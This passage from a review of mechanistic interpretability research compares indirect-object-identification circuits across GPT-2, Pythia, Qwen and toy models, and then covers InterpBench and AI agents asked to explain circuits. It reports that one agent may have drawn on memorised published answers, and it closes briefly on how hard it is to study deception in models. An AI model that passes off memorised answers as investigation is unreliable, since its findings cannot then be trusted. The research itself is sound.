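But a circuit's edges can transfer between kinds of prompt even when the signals they carry differ, because an edge carries everything one component sends to another. If head 9.9 reads one signal on giver-first prompts and another on recipient-first prompts, both can travel along the same edges, and a transferred circuit will preserve both. ACDC, as used in the frequency study, also keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so it can't show that two kinds of prompt use the edge at different positions. Finding such differences requires changing a single signal at a single position and checking whether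 the answer changes as predicted.

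## What the tasks show about other models and behaviours

A circuit that covers every version of a prompt still describes only one model, usually GPT-2 small. Researchers hope to use it to learn about other models and behaviours, but this can mean three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The circuit recurs in other models | Circuits found separately in several models and compared at a stated level: the same heads, the same roles or the same steps |
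| The method works on other models | Circuits that pass the usual tests in those models, whether or not they resemble the original |
| The method works on other kinds of behaviour | The same tests on tasks with a different structure, preferably ones the method's designers did not choose |

Interpretability tools can be useful even on a model that cannot contain the circuit found in GPT-2 small. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes indirect object identification in a version of Mamba with 370 million parameters. Mamba is not a transformer, so it has no attention heads to compare with those in GPT-2 small. It shifts the names one position forward and does the main computation in its 39th layer.

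### The same steps in different heads

Tigges and colleagues looked for recurring circuits within the Pythia family. They used the three tasks and a fourth, in which the model continues a sentence such as "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" or "she". They used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and at 154 points in training.

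Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of training text. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned indirect object identification. But individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed about the same. Yao and colleagues saw one head replace another in a similar way in their study of subject-verb agreement.

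To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers first worked out the circuit for indirect object identification in the fully trained Pythia-160M. It has three steps: early heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass this on, and the last heads favour the other name. They then scored each step throughout training:

score = effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step / effect of ablating all heads that could play that part

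For the S-inhibition heads, for example, the denominator is the effect of ablating every head that feeds into the name movers. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not change abruptly when heads swapped roles.

This is good evidence that the three steps persist, but the test could only find steps the researchers already knew about. At each checkpoint, they counted a head only if it behaved like one of the known types and ablating it hurt performance. A score of 50% also means that heads outside the account produce half of the effect. All Pythia models have the same basic design and training data, so they are more likely to resemble each other than models from different developers are.

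Even within the Pythia family, models perform indirect object identification differently. Pythia-160M does not use duplicate token heads, while larger models do. All the models have copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already appeared. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the logit of the correct name, but in Pythia they help because they mostly suppress the repeated name.

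Circuits also had more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for indirect object identification and agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of model sizes, but the size of a circuit in a small model is a poor guide to its size in a larger one.

### Comparisons beyond one family

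Even models with the same architecture and training recipe can differ. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from each other only in their random seed. All six get 98.9% to 99.8% of indirect object prompts right. The researchers tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in each model. For each combination, they patched in those heads' outputs from a prompt with a different answer and checked whether the model switched to that answer.

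GPT-2 small needed three heads for the switch to succeed often enough, and the other five models needed two each. With a stricter threshold of 95%, some of those five needed three. These counts depend heavily on the threshold, since a difference of 0.2 percentage points in success rate can decide whether a pair of heads passes. The results are a reason not to expect the same number of heads in every model, but they don't show that the models use different algorithms.

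Xu also tested indirect object identification on the three models used for greater-than, which come from different training pipelines. In each model, Xu selected groups of heads by where they attend and ablated one group at a time. For each model, the table lists the group whose removal lowered accuracy on indirect object identification the most.

| Model | Accuracy | Most damaging group | Fall in accuracy |
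|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | Previous token heads | 82 points |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | S-inhibition heads | 32 points |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | Name mover heads | 18 points |

Xu concludes that the search recipe carries over to new models but the circuit does not. The first claim is well supported, because in each model ablating at least one group of heads either did far more damage than ablating random heads from the same layers or reversed the model's preference. The second is less certain, because backup heads can hide a group's importance, as they do for the name movers in GPT-2 small. In Pythia 1B, ablating the name mover group alone slightly improved accuracy, but ablating it together with the S-inhibition group made the model prefer the wrong name. The three models may therefore be more alike than the table suggests. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small ranks the recipient above the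 giver on only 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' study, which is a reason for caution about the whole set-up.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) found that ablating a single head removed at least 80% of the logit difference in three Qwen2.5 models, while Pythia models needed two to five ablations. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped query attention, a design in which several heads share the same keys and values, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, this head is in the first layer, where it may supply something the model needs for almost any text. The control ablation can't rule this out because it removed a random head from a middle layer.

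Models may still have something in common that a comparison of heads would miss. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for directions in the residual stream along which activations vary a lot and changes affect the answer. In each of six models, from GPT-2 small to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, a single direction in a late layer controlled subject-verb agreement. In one example, reversing the activations along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

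Indirect object identification required directions at two positions, S2 and the last token. Together these directions spanned 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model, or at most 4.8% of the residual stream's width. Schiffman then fitted a linear map from the state at S2 to the state at the last token. A map fitted on one model predicted, on average, 60% of the change in another model's last-token state when the state at S2 was changed, compared with 77% for the second model's own map.

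Part of this agreement follows from the task, because the paired prompts differ only at S2 and any model that gets both right must carry information from there to the end. But the task doesn't require that a few dimensions be enough, or that a map from one model work in another. There is therefore better evidence that this coarse description and Tigges and colleagues' three steps recur across models than that any list of heads does.

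### Testing a method in a setting chosen by others

A claim about a method depends on whether the method still works when its designers can't choose a convenient setting, not on whether the circuits match. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes such a test for its method, which measures how a model's components respond when an experimenter changes other components. The original experiments used four much larger models and a fact-checking task. The new test uses GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, and takes the heads and their roles from published work.

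This changes the model, the task and the set of components at once, and the researchers could not pick heads that happened to suit their method. Success in such a test is more persuasive than success on another model with similar prompts, but a failure would be harder to interpret because any of the three changes could have caused it.

### Model organisms and toy models

Wang and colleagues justify their narrow task by comparing it to model organisms in biology. Biologists study a few species in detail because many of their findings hold for other species. Similarly, studying one behaviour in one model closely may reveal phenomena that occur more widely, even if the circuit itself does not recur.

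Some of these phenomena also appear in other models and tasks. Pythia has copy suppression heads, and Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit contains neurons that make the correct verb less likely. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads affect the logits directly, as in GPT-2 small. However, some of these heads don't attend to either name, so they can't all be name movers.

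A researcher at Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues did most of their work, has questioned whether studying a real model on such a narrow set of prompts teaches us much more than studying a toy model trained on those prompts. Sentences of exactly this form are rare in ordinary text, so training put little pressure on GPT-2 small to become good at them. Its components also have other functions on other text, so an account based on one kind of sentence may misdescribe them. Researchers can at least study everything a toy model was trained to do.

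In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained toy models on a simplified version of the task. The models have no MLP blocks and a vocabulary of six names and two markers. Each of the 60 possible prompts consists of a start marker, two names, one of those names again, and a second marker. The model should predict the name that appears only once.

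A model with one layer and one head gives each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads in that layer, it is always right. One head roughly adds the vectors of both names, and the other adds the correct name's vector and subtracts the wrong one's:

(correct + wrong) + (correct − wrong) = 2 × correct

The wrong name cancels out, though the real heads fit this description only approximately because the second head also contributes somewhat to the sum. A model with two layers of one head each solves the task differently. The first head gathers information that determines where the second head attends and what it copies. Accuracy falls to almost zero if the second head's queries can't use the first head's output.

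Studying either toy model would not have revealed the circuit in GPT-2 small, with its position signals, backup heads and negative heads. This counts against the idea that a toy model could replace the real one. The toy models also can't be used to explain why GPT-2 small sometimes gets the name wrong when the object is a bone, because their prompts contain no objects.

The comparison does not show why the two mechanisms differ. Adhikari suggests that models trained on many tasks develop needlessly complex circuits. But the toy models also lack MLP blocks, their prompts are all the same length, and their task does not require identifying which words are names. Any of these differences could make a simpler mechanism possible. The training data included all 60 prompts, so the toy models' perfect accuracy is not evidence that they would handle new ones.

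The objection is stronger when the goal is to understand what a component does in general. Studying GPT-2 small on one template shows how a head behaves on that template, but researchers need other text to find out what else it does. But someone who wants to know why a particular model fails on a particular kind of prompt has to study that model.

### Models trained to contain a known circuit

Researchers can also choose a circuit first and then train a model to use it. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers built this way. For 85 of them, the intended circuit comes from a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. The other solves indirect object identification with a simplified version of the circuit from GPT-2 small.

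The training method, strict interchange intervention training, has three parts:

1. The transformer learns to give the right answers.
2. The researchers assign each step of the program to particular components. They replace the value of one step with its value on another input, make the same replacement in the assigned components, and train the transformer to give the same output as the program.
3. They patch components that have no assigned step and train the transformer so that this leaves its answer unchanged.

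Without the third part, an assigned component could respond correctly to every replacement while an unassigned one also affected the result. Gupta and colleagues found this problem in models trained with an earlier version of the method. With the strict version, they know which components are in the circuit because they chose those components.

On 16 of the program-based models, ACDC recovered the circuit's edges clearly better than Subnetwork Probing did. Earlier tests on circuits found by hand had not settled which of the two was better. A randomly drawn ACDC result ranked higher than a randomly drawn Subnetwork Probing result about 74% of the time. EAP-IG was not significantly different from ACDC, and EAP did poorly.

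These results fit Hanna and colleagues' finding that EAP-IG is more reliable than EAP, but the way the models were made may have contributed to them. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in these models were very small, perhaps because training had continued until the models passed every replacement test. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them. Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst case, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large models. But a method could fail on it because of the small gradients and do better on an ordinary model.

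The models are also less realistic than GPT-2 small. The one for indirect object identification has 6 layers with 4 heads each, and each step of its circuit occupies an entire layer. Every model performs a single task, so a discovery method never has to separate the circuit from the many other things a language model does. However, their weights look more like those of ordinarily trained transformers than the weights of compiled Tracr models do. The circuits also depend on the type of ablation, because under zero ablation, components outside them affect the output.

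### Agents that have read the answer

Discovery methods return a list of components, and people then have to work out what each one does. Researchers have begun to give this job to AI agents, and the published circuits are an obvious test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, including those for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and for greater-than in GPT-2 small. The agent could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens and run patching experiments on prompts it wrote itself. It used these tools about 14 times per component, and GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the published ones.

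The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and could run no experiments of its own. The researchers then asked Claude to describe the circuit for indirect object identification without giving it any data. It listed all 16 heads that belong to five of the seven classes and described their roles. Its only mistakes in these classes were two extra heads among the duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised the circuit.

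The agent's work had not made this obvious. The agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and did not reproduce the published roles perfectly. To see how much it relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. At lower levels of noise, the agent may have been filling gaps from memory, or it may still have been able to make out the pattern.

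A famous circuit is a weak test for such an agent because an agent that investigates well and one that only remembers the circuit will give the same answer. Changing the names in the prompts doesn't help, since the head numbers and roles stay the same. The problem is milder for less famous circuits, but Claude could still guess a plausible algorithm for a task about which object is in which box, because researchers have described only a small number of mechanisms and new circuits often resemble them.

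The published account may also be wrong or incomplete, in which case the test rewards repeating the mistake. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published label.

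One remedy is to test agents on circuits they are unlikely to have read about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the InterpBench models and left out indirect object identification because agents might remember it. The best agents assigned 79% of components to the right one of five broad roles and correctly described 83% of the tasks. The 79% is less impressive because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so an agent that always chose that role would score 44%. When the agents had to describe what each component does in its circuit, the best score was 0.59 out of 1.

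Another remedy is a test that needs no answer key. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's output changed. If the heads have the same function, the change should be small. On indirect object identification, the original paper's groups of heads did much better than random groups, and the agent's groups were in between on average. The test can show that two heads belong in the same group, but not that the explanation of what they do is right.

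### Long outputs, reasoning and behaviour with no answer key

All three tasks involve predicting a single next token. Schiffman tested whether the agreement direction also matters in longer text by changing the activations along it at every step while six models wrote freely. All six began to make agreement errors. GPT-2 medium, for example, continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". Some errors involved "has" and "have", although Schiffman had found the direction using only forms of "be". This is good evidence that the mechanism is not limited to the test prompts. But a model can choose the form of each verb separately, even in a long text. The experiments do not test whether it can keep distant parts of a text consistent with each other, as an essay or a computer program requires.

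The tasks also involve little reasoning. GPT-2 small takes several internal steps to identify the indirect object, but it never outputs an intermediate result to use later. Khan and colleagues tested their agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, and the best agent correctly explained 8 of its 10 components. Adding three numbers is a harder calculation, but it still has a single short answer. Venkatesh did not test facts that require combining several pieces of knowledge, and Schiffman describes open-ended reasoning as future work. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more algorithms, in which case circuits could be less consistent between models than they found.

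Some behaviours, such as refusing a request, can be expressed in many different words, so no particular token is the correct answer. He and colleagues included a refusal mechanism in an audit of seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They stated their claims in advance, predicted how many interventions each would need, then tested them with a rule that limits the chance of accepting a false claim. Of 223 claims about circuits and refusal, 220 passed. So researchers can make precise, testable claims about behaviour outside the three tasks, but passing supports only the exact claim tested, such as that some set of at most two heads carries the answer.

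Deception and goal-directed reasoning, which Venkatesh also lists as untested, are harder still to test. A matched pair would need a second prompt that removes the model's reason to deceive and changes nothing else. Removing that reason may mean rewriting the whole situation, and patching would then also pick up components that respond to the other changes. The researcher would also have to decide which answers count as deceptive before scoring anything, whereas in indirect object identification the prompt determines whether "Mary" or "John" is correct.
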